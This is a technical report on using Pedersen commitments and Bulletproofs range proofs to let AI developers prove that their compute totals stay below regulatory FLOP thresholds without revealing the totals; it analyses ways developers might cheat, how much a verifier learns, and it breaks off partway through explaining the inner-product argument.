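# Range proofs for showing that a committed compute total is below a limit

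## Compute limits, committed totals and what a range proof shows

A range proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies between two public bounds. In AI governance, it would let a developer or data-centre operator commit to the amount of computation it has used and prove that the amount is at or below a legal or treaty limit, without disclosing the amount itself. Regulators measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform when they train or run a model.

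### Limits in force and the figures behind them

The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold that is now in force. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how it works. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Crossing the threshold is lawful, but the provider then has duties such as model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures. A proof that a model stayed below the threshold would therefore show that the presumption does not apply, though the Commission can still designate a model because of its capabilities.

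The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not delay those for the largest general-purpose models. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had its own threshold, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Treaty limits are still proposals, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

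Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Regulators can cross-check a report by estimating the total from the hardware (number of chips, speed, hours, utilisation) and again from the model (number of parameters, amount of training data), then comparing the two. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible, but warn that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two and that the method cannot reliably expose fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates.

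Simply publishing the total is unattractive to developers. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. A total can also be converted fairly directly into a training cost; they equate 10^25 FLOP with roughly $7 million.

The running example in this report is a developer that runs 4,096 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds). Each sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second, so each performs about 2.07×10^21 FLOP and the fleet performs about 8.5×10^24, against a limit of 10^25. In units of 10^9 FLOP, the hidden total v is 8,493,465,600,000,000, the limit B is 10^16 and the headroom d = B − v is 1,506,534,400,000,000. The range within a factor of two of this total is 4.2×10^24 to 1.7×10^25 FLOP, which includes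 the limit, so the cross-check could not show whether the developer is above or below it.

The EU threshold applies to a single model, whereas the example adds up all the computation a fleet did. The fleet total is less specific, but it gives an upper bound. If all the work on these chips in these 60 days came to less than 10^25 FLOP, so did the part of any training run done on them in that time. The provider would still have to add the model's computation from earlier periods and other sites.

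### Compute accounting

The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, give the fullest account of how a trustworthy total might be produced. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auditable computer, the guarantee processor, which observes what the chip does and signs statements about it, called receipts. Suppose devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to some result K. The guarantee processors can combine the three receipts into one stating that K took X + Y + Z FLOP, and then reduce that to a receipt for the verifier stating only that K took less than L.

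In that design, the verifier relies on the hardware both to measure the compute and to compare the total with L. A range proof could replace the hardware's comparison. The hardware would then only have to measure correctly and commit to the result, and anyone could check by arithmetic that the committed total is below L.

Petrie and colleagues reserve the term *compute accounting* for the harder task of showing that a developer has trained no model above a threshold. The developer must verifiably account for every workload in its data centres, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that the workloads together use up the data centres' full capacity. They take the term from Baker and colleagues, whose *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a slightly looser standard, that the declared uses should explain a high fraction of all computation, ideally 100%. One of its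 methods converts declared operations into chip-hours by dividing them by the product of the chip's theoretical operations per hour and its utilisation, the share of peak speed that the workload achieves. The verifier deliberately estimates both factors high, so that a declaration explains fewer chip-hours.

That caution puts honest developers at a disadvantage. The example fleet ran for 5,898,240 chip-hours. If its chips have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, their true utilisation is 40%, but a verifier who assumes 50% will find that the declared work accounts for only 80% of the hours.

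Adding up compute across many chips can count the same operations twice, a problem Petrie and Aarne (2025) address in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and passes the data back with a note that it took 3,000 FLOP to produce. If the first accelerator adds that figure to its own tally, it gets 5,000, though the two have performed only 3,000 in total. Petrie and Aarne's solution is for every device to keep a separate entry for each source and, when data arrives, to raise an entry only if the incoming figure is higher. This problem arises when measuring how much compute went into one model. For a fleet total, each accelerator reports only its own operations, so a plain sum is correct.

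### Metering on chips in 2026

No commercial accelerator yet offers a counter that an outsider could rely on. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, report that commercial GPUs lack tamper-evident usage monitoring and that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the device's counters. Even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log, though it has performance counters that track floating-point operations, among other things. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter compute but also the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", a grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

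Estimates of the wait for new chips are similar. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop them and another four years for them to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate six to ten years for the full cycle of verification-grade custom silicon. Petrie and Aarne's shorter estimate of one to three years is for a stopgap, a best-effort enclosure that operators could deploy in existing data centres. Its security requirements are lower because Petrie and Aarne separate verification from enforcement. A device that must block forbidden work has to disable itself under attack, but verification only requires that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

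Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that needs no new chips. Auditor-controlled network taps would record traffic between machines, and the developer would commit to intermediate results during training and provide zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen steps. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. That estimate deserves some caution because the design covers only dense pre-training (the initial training phase of models that use all their parameters for every input) and the paper lists thirteen open problems.

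### The cryptographic vocabulary

A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. It is hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the value, and binding, meaning whoever made it cannot later claim a different value.

Most of the following sections use the *Pedersen commitment*, C = vG + rH, where v is the value, r is a random number called the blinding, and G and H are fixed public elements of a prime-order group. The group is a set with an addition rule that makes it easy to compute vG from v but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to recover a large, random v from vG (the discrete logarithm problem). The blinding is essential because compute totals are small by cryptographic standards. The example's v is below 10^16, so a well-known search method could recover it from vG alone in about 10^8 steps. With a uniformly random r, C has the same distribution for every v,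 so C alone reveals nothing about v, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

Binding is weaker because it depends on nobody knowing the number x for which H = xG. A developer who knew x could open C to any false value v′ by presenting r′ = r + (v − v′)/x as the blinding. A future quantum computer that could find x would therefore allow false openings, but it could not extract the totals from commitments that developers had already published.

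Pedersen commitments also add up:

C₁ + C₂ = (v₁ + v₂)G + (r₁ + r₂)H.

Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, whose blinding factor is the sum of their blinding factors. An inspector who holds one commitment from each of the 4,096 accelerators can therefore compute a commitment to the fleet total without help and without learning any individual count.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Formally, someone without the secret could have produced a transcript that looks the same as a real one, so the transcript cannot carry any information about the secret. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover can make the verifier accept a false statement only with negligible probability.

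A range proof for a Pedersen commitment C should show that the prover *knows* a value v and a blinding r such that C = vG + rH and v lies between 0 and the cap. Gopalakrishna (2026) states it this way in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, a paper about software agents that handle client orders under spending caps. The statement must refer to the prover's knowledge because C hides v perfectly. For any value, some blinding would open C to it, so "C contains a number below the limit" is true of every commitment. Standard range proofs cover intervals from 0 to 2^n − 1, so a limit like 10^16 first needs converting into that form.

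Many proofs are first designed as an exchange in which the verifier sends random challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces each challenge with a hash of everything exchanged so far, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and file it. The hash must cover the full statement and its context, which for a compute declaration means the limit, the reporting period and the list of accelerators. Otherwise, a developer might present an old proof as a new one.

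A *SNARK* is a short non-interactive proof that a general computation was done correctly. In this report, the term always refers to the zero-knowledge form. The prover first expresses the computation as a list of polynomial equations, called constraints, and the number of constraints largely determines how much computation the prover must do to make the proof. The constraints for a range check are a small part of this list, alongside those for anything else the developer wants to prove about its records.

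All these systems need public parameters, such as G and H. A *transparent setup* generates them from public randomness, for instance by hashing a published phrase, a procedure anyone can repeat. Some SNARKs instead generate them from a secret, which its makers must destroy because anyone with a copy could forge proofs.

Four measures recur in the comparisons: proof size in bytes, verifier time, prover time and the kind of setup. Gopalakrishna's proof for a 32-bit value, for example, is 608 bytes long and has a transparent setup. It took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on a single virtual processor core.

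### What the proof leaves open

A developer who commits to zero for every accelerator can still produce a valid range proof, because the proof depends only on the committed number and doesn't establish that it matches what the chips did. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and sees it, rather than the computation needed for proving, as what limits such schemes. That paper is about orders and client records, but the point applies even more strongly to chip counters, because the developer owns the machines that keep the record.

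Gopalakrishna's preferred remedy is to place the prover next to the source of the data and have the source sign the commitment. In a fleet, each accelerator's meter would make and sign its own commitment, so the developer could not choose the number. The paper also uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it is running. The enclave's attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the Fiat–Shamir hash of the proof includes the attestation, so nobody can pair the proof with a different attestation or commitment. Gopalakrishna tested this against a mock authority whose root key anyone could derive, and acknowledges that the test establishes no security property.

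Even with real hardware, the attestation would certify which program made the commitment, but not what data that program received. On the GPUs that Monfared and colleagues describe, an attested program could read a forged counter and correctly commit to its reading. The commitment would still have some value as evidence, because a developer who has published it cannot change the figure after a whistleblower or an inspector finds the real logs.

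Accelerators left out of the sum are a separate problem that better counters cannot fix. In the example, the headroom equals the output of about 726 accelerators over the 60 days. A developer running 727 undeclared accelerators at the same rate in another building would exceed the limit, but its proof for the declared 4,096 would remain valid.

A developer can also leave work out of the total by labeling it as something else. Petrie and Aarne describe a company that declares 80% of its compute as inference (running finished models for users) and 20% as training, when the whole facility is busy with one training run. Loose definitions leave room for this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Committing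 to the total for the whole fleet avoids the argument over labels, but it uses up room under the limit on work that the law may not count.

Finding missing chips takes physical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors at a known site count chips by their unique identifiers and compare the building's actual power draw with the draw expected from the declared chips. Unknown sites are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the building may not be. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more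 than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site the size of the entire example fleet would draw roughly 4 megawatts.

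## From "below the limit" to a range statement

The limit in the running example, 10^16 units, lies between 2^53 and 2^54, so a standard range proof on the total v cannot test it directly. A 54-bit proof would show only that v is below about 1.8×10^16, which is 80% over the limit. A 53-bit proof would show that v is below about 9.0×10^15. The example fleet, at 8.49×10^15, would pass, but a fleet that had used 9.5×10^15 would fail despite being within the limit.

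The prover can avoid this problem by proving something about the headroom d = B − v instead. The total v is at or below the limit B exactly when d is zero or more, whatever the legal limit is.

### Subtracting the total from the limit

The verifier starts with the public limit B and the commitment C_v = vG + rH. From these it computes

C_d = B·G − C_v = (B − v)G + (−r)H.

The result, C_d, is a Pedersen commitment to d with blinding factor −r. The prover knows d and −r, so it can make a range proof for C_d showing that d lies in [0, 2^n). The next section explains how a Bulletproofs prover does this. The width n must satisfy 2^n > B so that a fleet that used no compute, with d = B, can still prove its claim.

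In Gopalakrishna's system for spending caps, too, the verifier does the subtraction itself. If the prover supplied C_d, it could commit to any number within the range and prove the range for that number instead of the real difference. The verifier can't do the subtraction with commitments that can't be added or subtracted, such as plain hashes. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), explains that the prover must then make a fresh commitment to the difference and prove in zero knowledge that it holds the right value.

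The limit has to come from the regulator. Gopalakrishna keeps caps in a registry that the policy owners sign, because an agent that could write its own cap would register a loose one. For compute, the regulator would also need to fix the unit. If a developer filed its total in units of 10^10 FLOP and the verifier compared it with a limit in units of 10^9, the filing would understate the total tenfold and the proof would still be valid.

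Any other interval reduces to the same kind of statement. To show that z lies between a and b, Christ and colleagues prove that z − a and b − z are both in the standard range. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (Morais, Koens and colleagues, 2019) handles the upper end by shifting z instead of subtracting it from b. For a compute limit, this method proves that v + 2^n − 1 − B lies in [0, 2^n). That number equals 2^n − 1 − d, which is in the range exactly when d is, so both methods prove the same thing.

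### Wraparound

Pedersen commitments hold numbers modulo p, the order of the group, so −2 and p − 2 are the same number and "d is not negative" has no meaning by itself. The proof instead shows that d lies in the range [0, 2^n), which is correct only if no total that breaks the limit can give a d in that range. A toy case with p = 101 and a limit of 10 shows what can go wrong.

| Committed total v | d = 10 − v, modulo 101 | n = 4 (d below 16) | n = 6 (d below 64) | n = 7 (d below 128) |
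|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 12 | 99 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 60 | 51 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 96 | 15 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

With n = 7, the check accepts every total, since every number modulo 101 is below 128. With n = 6, it rejects a total of 12 but accepts 60. With n = 4, it rejects both but still accepts 96, nearly ten times the limit. Reducing n further won't work, because three bits can't cover all the valid headrooms from 0 to 10. The verifier also needs some assurance about the size of v.

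Suppose the verifier knows that v is a whole number between 0 and some maximum V. A false total is then at least B + 1 and at most V, so its d, taken modulo p, lies between p − (V − B) and p − 1. The range check rejects all of these if

V − B + 2^n ≤ p.

In the toy case with n = 4, V can be as high as 95, and 96 is the first total above the limit that passes. If a second range proof with the same n provides the assurance about v, then V = 2^n − 1, and 2^(n+1) ≤ p is sufficient. In the toy case, n = 5 meets that condition, but n = 6 does not, and a total of 60 would then pass both proofs. Morais and colleagues say informally that 2^n should be considerably smaller than the group but large enough for every valid amount.

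Other tests for non-negative numbers have the same weakness. Every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares and no negative integer is, so a prover could show that d is not negative by exhibiting four squares that sum to d. Christ and colleagues point out that this fails modulo 5, where 0² + 1² + 2² + 2² = 9 equals −1. The problem also arises in proofs about remainders. In *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025), the prover has to show that v is the remainder when s is divided by a known prime q, which means s = v + kq for some whole number k. Modulo the group order, a suitable k exists for every v, so the paper adds range checks on both v and k to keep v + kq from wrapping.

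Real groups leave enormous slack. The group in Gopalakrishna's implementation, ristretto255, has an order just above 2^252, or about 7×10^75. For its true total to wrap, a fleet would have to perform some 10^84 FLOP. The practical danger is therefore a false entry, where someone commits to p − 1,000 and so records −1,000 units of compute. (Some SNARKs work modulo much smaller primes, where honest totals can wrap too, and their circuits split each number into limbs.)

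### One proof or many

How many range proofs the verifier needs depends on who makes the commitments.

Suppose first that each accelerator has a trusted meter, which signs its commitment and guarantees that the committed value is a whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. There are 4,096 = 2^12 accelerators, so the total is below 2^76. With a 64-bit proof for d, the size condition requires p to be at least about 2^76 + 2^64, and ristretto255's p exceeds that by a factor of about 2^176. A single range proof on d is then enough. The verifier adds the 4,096 signed commitments, subtracts the sum from B·G and checks that proof. This case is hypothetical until such meters exist.

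If the operator makes the commitments, it can enter a negative number. Suppose the example fleet runs for 90 days instead of 60 and its true total is 1.27×10^16 units, well over the limit. The operator records 4,095 accelerators correctly and enters −3×10^15 for the last one. The sum is now about 9.7×10^15, so d is positive and the proof for d verifies. Because the commitments are perfectly hiding, the commitment to the false entry looks like all the others.

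A second proof, showing that the sum is not negative, would not catch this, because the false sum is an ordinary positive number with the negative amount already included. Only a range proof on each entry, taken before the verifier adds them up, rules out the trick. The operator then has to supply 4,097 range statements, one for each counter and one for d. Aggregation makes this practical, as a later section shows.

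This problem arose earlier in private payment systems. In confidential transactions, which hide the amounts paid, the sender proves that the outputs do not exceed the inputs. Christ and colleagues explain that the sender must also prove each output positive, since a negative output would let the sender create coins from nothing. A closer parallel is Provisions, a protocol described by Morais and colleagues. A Bitcoin exchange uses it to prove that it holds enough to repay its customers. The exchange has an interest in making its customers' total balance look small, just as a data-centre operator may want its compute to look small, and it could do so by inventing an account with a negative balance. Provisions therefore includes a proof that every balance is positive.

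An operator who makes its own commitments can still enter false zeros, but the proofs for the separate counters limit how much one false entry can hide. This matters if inspectors check a sample. In the 90-day case, each accelerator actually performed about 3.1×10^12 units. Because an entry can't go below zero, it can hide at most that much, so the operator must falsify at least 881 entries to bring the total under the limit. An inspector who has ten random commitments opened and compares them with reliable local records will find a false one about 91% of the time. Without these proofs, the operator could use a single large negative entry, which the same inspection would find about once in 400 attempts.

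In an intermediate arrangement, the operator publishes only one commitment, to the total. Gopalakrishna's prover does this for a single order amount and proves ranges for both v and d. If a developer commits to one total and never uses it again, the proof for v adds little, because a dishonest developer could commit to zero as easily as to a negative number. The proof for v becomes necessary if the total will be added to a later sum. The EU threshold is cumulative, so a developer may have to add this quarter's figure to the next one, and a negative figure would cancel part of a real one. A fleet with trusted meters at one site and declared figures at another needs proofs only for the declared figures and for d.

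### Bit widths and units

The limits in this field have too many bits for common software if compute is counted in single operations. The table gives the number of bits that d needs for each limit, in single FLOP and in units of 10^9 FLOP. Two of the limits come from the rules for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that cannot find out how much compute went into the original model must compare the compute used for its modification with a third of 10^25 FLOP or a third of 10^23 FLOP, depending on the kind of model.

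| Limit in FLOP | Bits for raw FLOP | Bits in units of 10^9 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One third of 10^23 | 75 | 45 |
| 10^23 | 77 | 47 |
| One third of 10^25 | 82 | 52 |
| 10^25 | 84 | 54 |
| 10^26 | 87 | 57 |

Range-proof libraries commonly stop at 64 bits. Gopalakrishna, for instance, measured widths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits. In units of 10^9 FLOP, 64 bits can represent values up to about 1.8×10^28 FLOP, which covers every limit in the table. A developer would prove the example's 54-bit headroom with a 64-bit proof. The extra ten bits are harmless because the size condition still holds by a wide margin.

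The prover can keep raw FLOP as the unit by splitting d into d₁·2^64 + d₀, committing to each part and giving a 64-bit range proof for each. The verifier then checks that 2^64·C₁ + C₀ equals C_d. This doubles the number of range statements, and nobody can use the added precision, so rescaling seems the better choice.

Counting in raw FLOP also causes a separate problem in the meters. A 64-bit register that counts single operations at 4×10^14 per second overflows after less than 13 hours and starts again from zero. This is also wraparound, but it happens in the hardware before the total is committed, so a range proof can't detect it.

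### Rounding

A change of unit means rounding. If each meter rounds its readings up, the recorded total is never less than the true total, so if the recorded total is within the limit, the true total is too. Rounding down or to the nearest unit would make it possible to prove that a fleet slightly over the limit was under it.

The price of rounding up is a small overcount. The fleet takes one reading for each of its 5,898,240 chip-hours, and each reading gains less than one unit. The total overcount is therefore below about 5.9×10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of the fleet's compute, or roughly what one accelerator does in 15 seconds. (At exactly the stated speed there would be no overcount at all, because an hour's work comes to 1.44×10^9 units with nothing left over. Real readings will not be so neat.)

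Much coarser units would still be acceptable. In units of 10^16 FLOP, the limit is 10^9, which fits in 30 bits, so a 32-bit proof would be enough. The overcount could then reach 5.9×10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the limit. This would matter only to a developer very close to the limit, who could remove most of the overcount by rounding once a day instead of once an hour.

Measurement errors are far larger. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates of training compute within a 30% margin, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Erben and colleagues also recommend allowing a margin of error, because the usual methods give only approximations. The range proof does not correct any such error. If the true figure may be 30% higher than the recorded one, the example fleet's 8.49×10^24 could stand for as much as 1.10×10^25, which is over the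 limit. To cover that possibility, a regulator would have to lower B to about 7.7×10^24, and the fleet would fail. Good meters could make the margin much smaller, which is probably a stronger argument for meters than any gain in the cryptography.

### Strict limits and limits that are not whole numbers

The EU presumption applies to training compute "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, in the Act's wording as quoted by Erben and colleagues. A model at exactly 10^25 FLOP is outside it, so the developer needs to show v ≤ B, which is equivalent to d ≥ 0. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly uses "exceed" for the 10^23 FLOP figure that helps to identify general-purpose models. If a treaty instead forbade runs "of 10^25 FLOP or more", the developer would have to show v < B. Because v is a whole number of units, this is the same as v ≤ B − 1, so the verifier uses B − 1 in place of B when computing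 C_d.

A third of 10^25 FLOP is 3,333,333,333,333,333⅓ units. The verifier should round this limit down. Recorded totals are whole numbers, so rounding down excludes no total that is within the exact limit, while rounding up would admit a total slightly above it.

The ordinary rule for modifiers, as Freshfields describes it, sets a relative limit. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Subtraction works here too, even when both figures are secret. If C_o commits to the original compute and C_m to the modification, anyone can compute C_o − 3C_m, which commits to the original figure minus three times the modification. A range proof on that commitment shows that the modification stayed within a third. But whoever makes the proof must know both figures and both blindings, so the original developer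 would have to share its figure and blinding with the modifier in confidence, or the two would have to make the proof jointly. Both commitments must also hold values of known, limited size, or the difference could wrap around.

### What the verifier learns

Gopalakrishna describes a passing proof as giving the verifier one bit, namely that the claim is true. For the example fleet, that places the total between 0 and 10^25 FLOP. How much the verifier learns from this depends on what it already knew. If the chips have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, 4,096 of them could do at most 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 60 days. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of peak, so an outsider would have guessed a total between 4.2×10^24 and 1.27×10^25 FLOP. The proof rules out the part of that range above 10^25 FLOP. It also shows that average utilisation was no higher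 than 47%, which might be useful to a competitor.

The width of the proof can reveal more than the developer intends. The fleet's headroom, d, is about 1.5×10^15 units, so the shortest proof that works is 51 bits wide. That width also shows that d is below 2.25×10^15, and therefore that the total is above 7.75×10^24 FLOP. The regulator should fix one width for everybody, wide enough for a total of zero.

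Each further limit narrows the range again. If a developer proves that its total is below 10^25 FLOP but cannot prove that it is below a third of that, the total is between 3.3×10^24 and 10^25. A verifier that may choose new limits as it goes can halve the range each time by binary search. Ten answers would narrow the example total to a range about 10^22 FLOP wide, the output of five accelerators, and 54 answers would give the exact number of units. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because each answer reveals only what the developer agreed to prove. The rules have to prevent it by fixing the full list of limits in advance.

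Sixty daily proofs that the running total is below 10^25 FLOP give the verifier no more information about that total than the last proof alone, because a running total never falls. Daily tests against a lower limit can reveal more, because they show when the total crosses it. Suppose the fleet also tests its total every day against a third of 10^25 FLOP. Running at a steady rate, it passes every test up to day 23 and fails on day 24. An observer who assumes the rate will continue can estimate the 60-day total to within a few per cent, at between 8.3×10^24 and 8.7×10^24 FLOP. The true figure is 8.49×10^24.

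Each daily commitment also needs a fresh blinding. If a developer used the same r two days running, subtracting one commitment from the other would cancel the blinding and leave only the day's compute multiplied by G. The day's compute could then be found by the search that blinding is meant to prevent.

A refusal also reveals information. In Gopalakrishna's test, a client's order of $12.5 million exceeds a cap of $10 million, and the honest prover declines to make a proof, so the other side can infer that the order was over the cap. The same inference follows for compute, unless the developer sometimes declines when it could have passed. Under the EU rules, a refusal at 10^25 would reveal little, because a provider whose model crosses that threshold has to notify the Commission anyway. Refusing a customer or a foreign government could reveal much more, because the developer owes them no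 such notice. A developer who wants to avoid this can adopt a policy of responding only to requests about limits prescribed by law, so that refusing a request about any other limit reveals nothing about its total.

Outsiders can also learn something from the timing of proofs. Gopalakrishna notes that observers can see who asked for which check and how often, and that a burst of order checks would reveal trading activity. Similarly, if a developer suddenly files a proof against a 10^26 limit, observers may guess that its total has passed 10^25. Gopalakrishna suggests padding and batching the requests but did not test either. For compute declarations, having every developer file on the same date against the same set of limits would remove most of the signal, though some of the proofs would be unnecessary.

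## How a Bulletproofs range proof works

Bulletproofs is a protocol for proving that a Pedersen commitment holds a number between 0 and 2^n − 1. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues designed it for confidential transactions and presented it in *Bulletproofs* (2018). The best range proofs for such transactions then took about 3.8 kilobytes each, while a 64-bit Bulletproof takes less than 0.7 kilobytes and has a transparent setup. The cryptocurrency Monero adopted Bulletproofs, according to a tutorial by zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software.

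For a compute limit, the prover applies the protocol to the commitment C_d = dG + γH, which the verifier has already computed by subtraction. Here d is the headroom and γ is the blinding factor (−r in the previous section). The toy case from that section illustrates the steps. Arithmetic is modulo 101, the limit is 10 and the total is 7, so a 4-bit proof must show that the headroom d = 3 lies between 0 and 15.

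### Conditions on the bits

The prover writes d in binary, lowest bit first, as a vector a_L with n entries. For d = 3, a_L is (1, 1, 0, 0). It then subtracts 1 from every entry to get a second vector, a_R = (0, 0, −1, −1). Let w be the vector of weights (1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1)). The notation ⟨a, b⟩ stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and a ∘ b stands for the vector of the products before adding. The number d is in range if

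⟨a_L, w⟩ = d,  a_R = a_L − 1,  a_L ∘ a_R = 0.

The last condition forces every entry of a_L to be a bit, because x(x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. If a developer's total is 12, its headroom is −2, or 99 modulo 101, which four bits can't represent because their weighted sum is at most 15. The developer could still set a_L to (99, 0, 0, 0), which has the right weighted sum, but the first entry of a_L ∘ a_R would then be 99 × 98, which is 6 modulo 101 instead of the required 0.

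The prover commits to both vectors at once. The public parameters include 2n further group elements, g = (g₁, …, g_n) and h = (h₁, …, h_n), and the prover sends

A = ⟨a_L, g⟩ + ⟨a_R, h⟩ + αH,

where α is a random blinding. This is a Pedersen commitment with many slots. A single 32-byte element fixes all 2n entries, which is where most of the compression comes from.

### From many equations to one

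The conditions amount to 2n + 1 separate equations about hidden numbers. Checking that the n products in a_L ∘ a_R add up to zero would not prove that each product is zero, because non-zero products can cancel. For example, the developer with a total of 12 could commit to a_L = (1, 1, −4, 14). Its weighted sum is 1 + 2 − 16 + 112 = 99, as required. The products are 0, 0, 20 and 182, which add up to 202, or zero modulo 101.

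The verifier prevents this by sending a random number y after the prover has committed. The products get the weights 1, y, y² and y³. For the dishonest vector, the sum becomes 20y² + 182y³, and the only non-zero y that makes it zero modulo 101 is 1. The developer chose its vector before seeing y, so its chance of success is 1 in 100. In general, at most n − 1 non-zero values of y can make a false sum zero. With 64 bits and a group of about 7×10^75 elements, the chance of success is negligible.

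Writing Y for the vector (1, y, y², …, y^(n−1)), the conditions become three inner products:

⟨a_L, w⟩ = d,  ⟨a_L − 1 − a_R, Y⟩ = 0,  ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ Y⟩ = 0.

A second challenge, z, merges them. The prover multiplies the equation for d by z² and the one in the middle by z, adds all three, and rearranges the result so that a_L appears only on the left of a single inner product and a_R only on the right:

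⟨a_L − z, Y ∘ (a_R + z) + z²w⟩ = z²d + δ(y, z).

Adding a number to a vector, or subtracting one from it, here means doing so in every entry. The correction term, δ(y, z) = (z − z²)(1 + y + … + y^(n−1)) − z³(2^n − 1), contains no secret values, so the verifier can compute it alone.

In the toy case, take y = 3 and z = 2. The left vector is (−1, −1, −2, −2), the right vector is (6, 14, 25, 59), and their inner product is −188. Since z²d is 12 and δ is −200, z²d + δ is also −188, or 14 modulo 101.

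### Blinding the vectors

If the prover sent these two vectors, the verifier could check the equation directly, but it could also work out the bits. The verifier knows that z is 2, so an entry of −1 in the left vector must come from a bit of 1, and an entry of −2 from a bit of 0.

The prover therefore prepares two random vectors, s_L and s_R, and commits to them in an element S, built just like A, with its own blinding ρ. It sends S together with A, before it learns y and z. Then it adds multiples of the random vectors to the real ones:

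e(X) = a_L − z + s_L·X
f(X) = Y ∘ (a_R + z + s_R·X) + z²w.

At X = 0, these vectors equal the earlier ones. Their inner product is a quadratic, t(X) = t₀ + t₁X + t₂X², whose constant term t₀ must equal z²d + δ(y, z). The prover commits to the other two coefficients with T₁ = t₁G + τ₁H and T₂ = t₂G + τ₂H. It doesn't send a commitment to t₀, because the verifier can compute one from C_d.

The verifier then sends a last random number, x, and the prover replies with t̂ = t(x), its blinding τ = τ₂x² + τ₁x + z²γ, and the blinding μ = α + ρx for the vectors. In the simplest version of the protocol, the prover also sends the vectors e = e(x) and f = f(x). These reveal nothing about the bits, because each entry of e includes a uniformly random number multiplied by x, and f is masked in the same way.

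The verifier checks the value t̂ against the commitments:

t̂G + τH = z²C_d + δ(y, z)G + xT₁ + x²T₂.

If t₀ were wrong, the two sides would correspond to two different quadratics, both fixed before x was known. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so a random x would almost certainly expose the difference. Bünz and colleagues point out that the verifier uses the commitment to the secret value only in this equation. The Frozen Heart flaw, described below, depends on this.

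The verifier also has to know that e and f come from the vectors in A and S. It can compute a commitment to the correct e and f without knowing them:

P = A + xS − z(g₁ + … + g_n) + ⟨zY + z²w, h′⟩ − μH.

Here h′ is the public list h with its i-th element divided by y^(i−1). The prover committed to a_R before y was chosen, and this division supplies the missing powers of y. An honest prover's vectors satisfy P = ⟨e, g⟩ + ⟨f, h′⟩. Finally, the verifier checks that t̂ = ⟨e, f⟩.

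### Halving the vectors

The two vectors contain 2n numbers, or 4,096 bytes for a 64-bit proof. The *inner-product argument* replaces them with something much shorter. (zkSecurity's tutorial says that sending them would reveal too much, but Bünz and colleagues state that the blinded vectors are not secret. The only purpose of this step is to save space, so the argument itself doesn't need to hide anything.)

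The verifier adds t̂Q to P, where Q is one more public element, scaled by a fresh challenge. The prover then has to show that it knows e and f with

P = ⟨e, g⟩ + ⟨f, h⟩ + ⟨e, f⟩Q,

where P now includes the added term and h stands for the rescaled list h′. A round of the argument turns this into the same claim about vectors half as long.

The prover cuts e, f, g and h into a lower half and an upper half and sends two group elements containing the cross terms:

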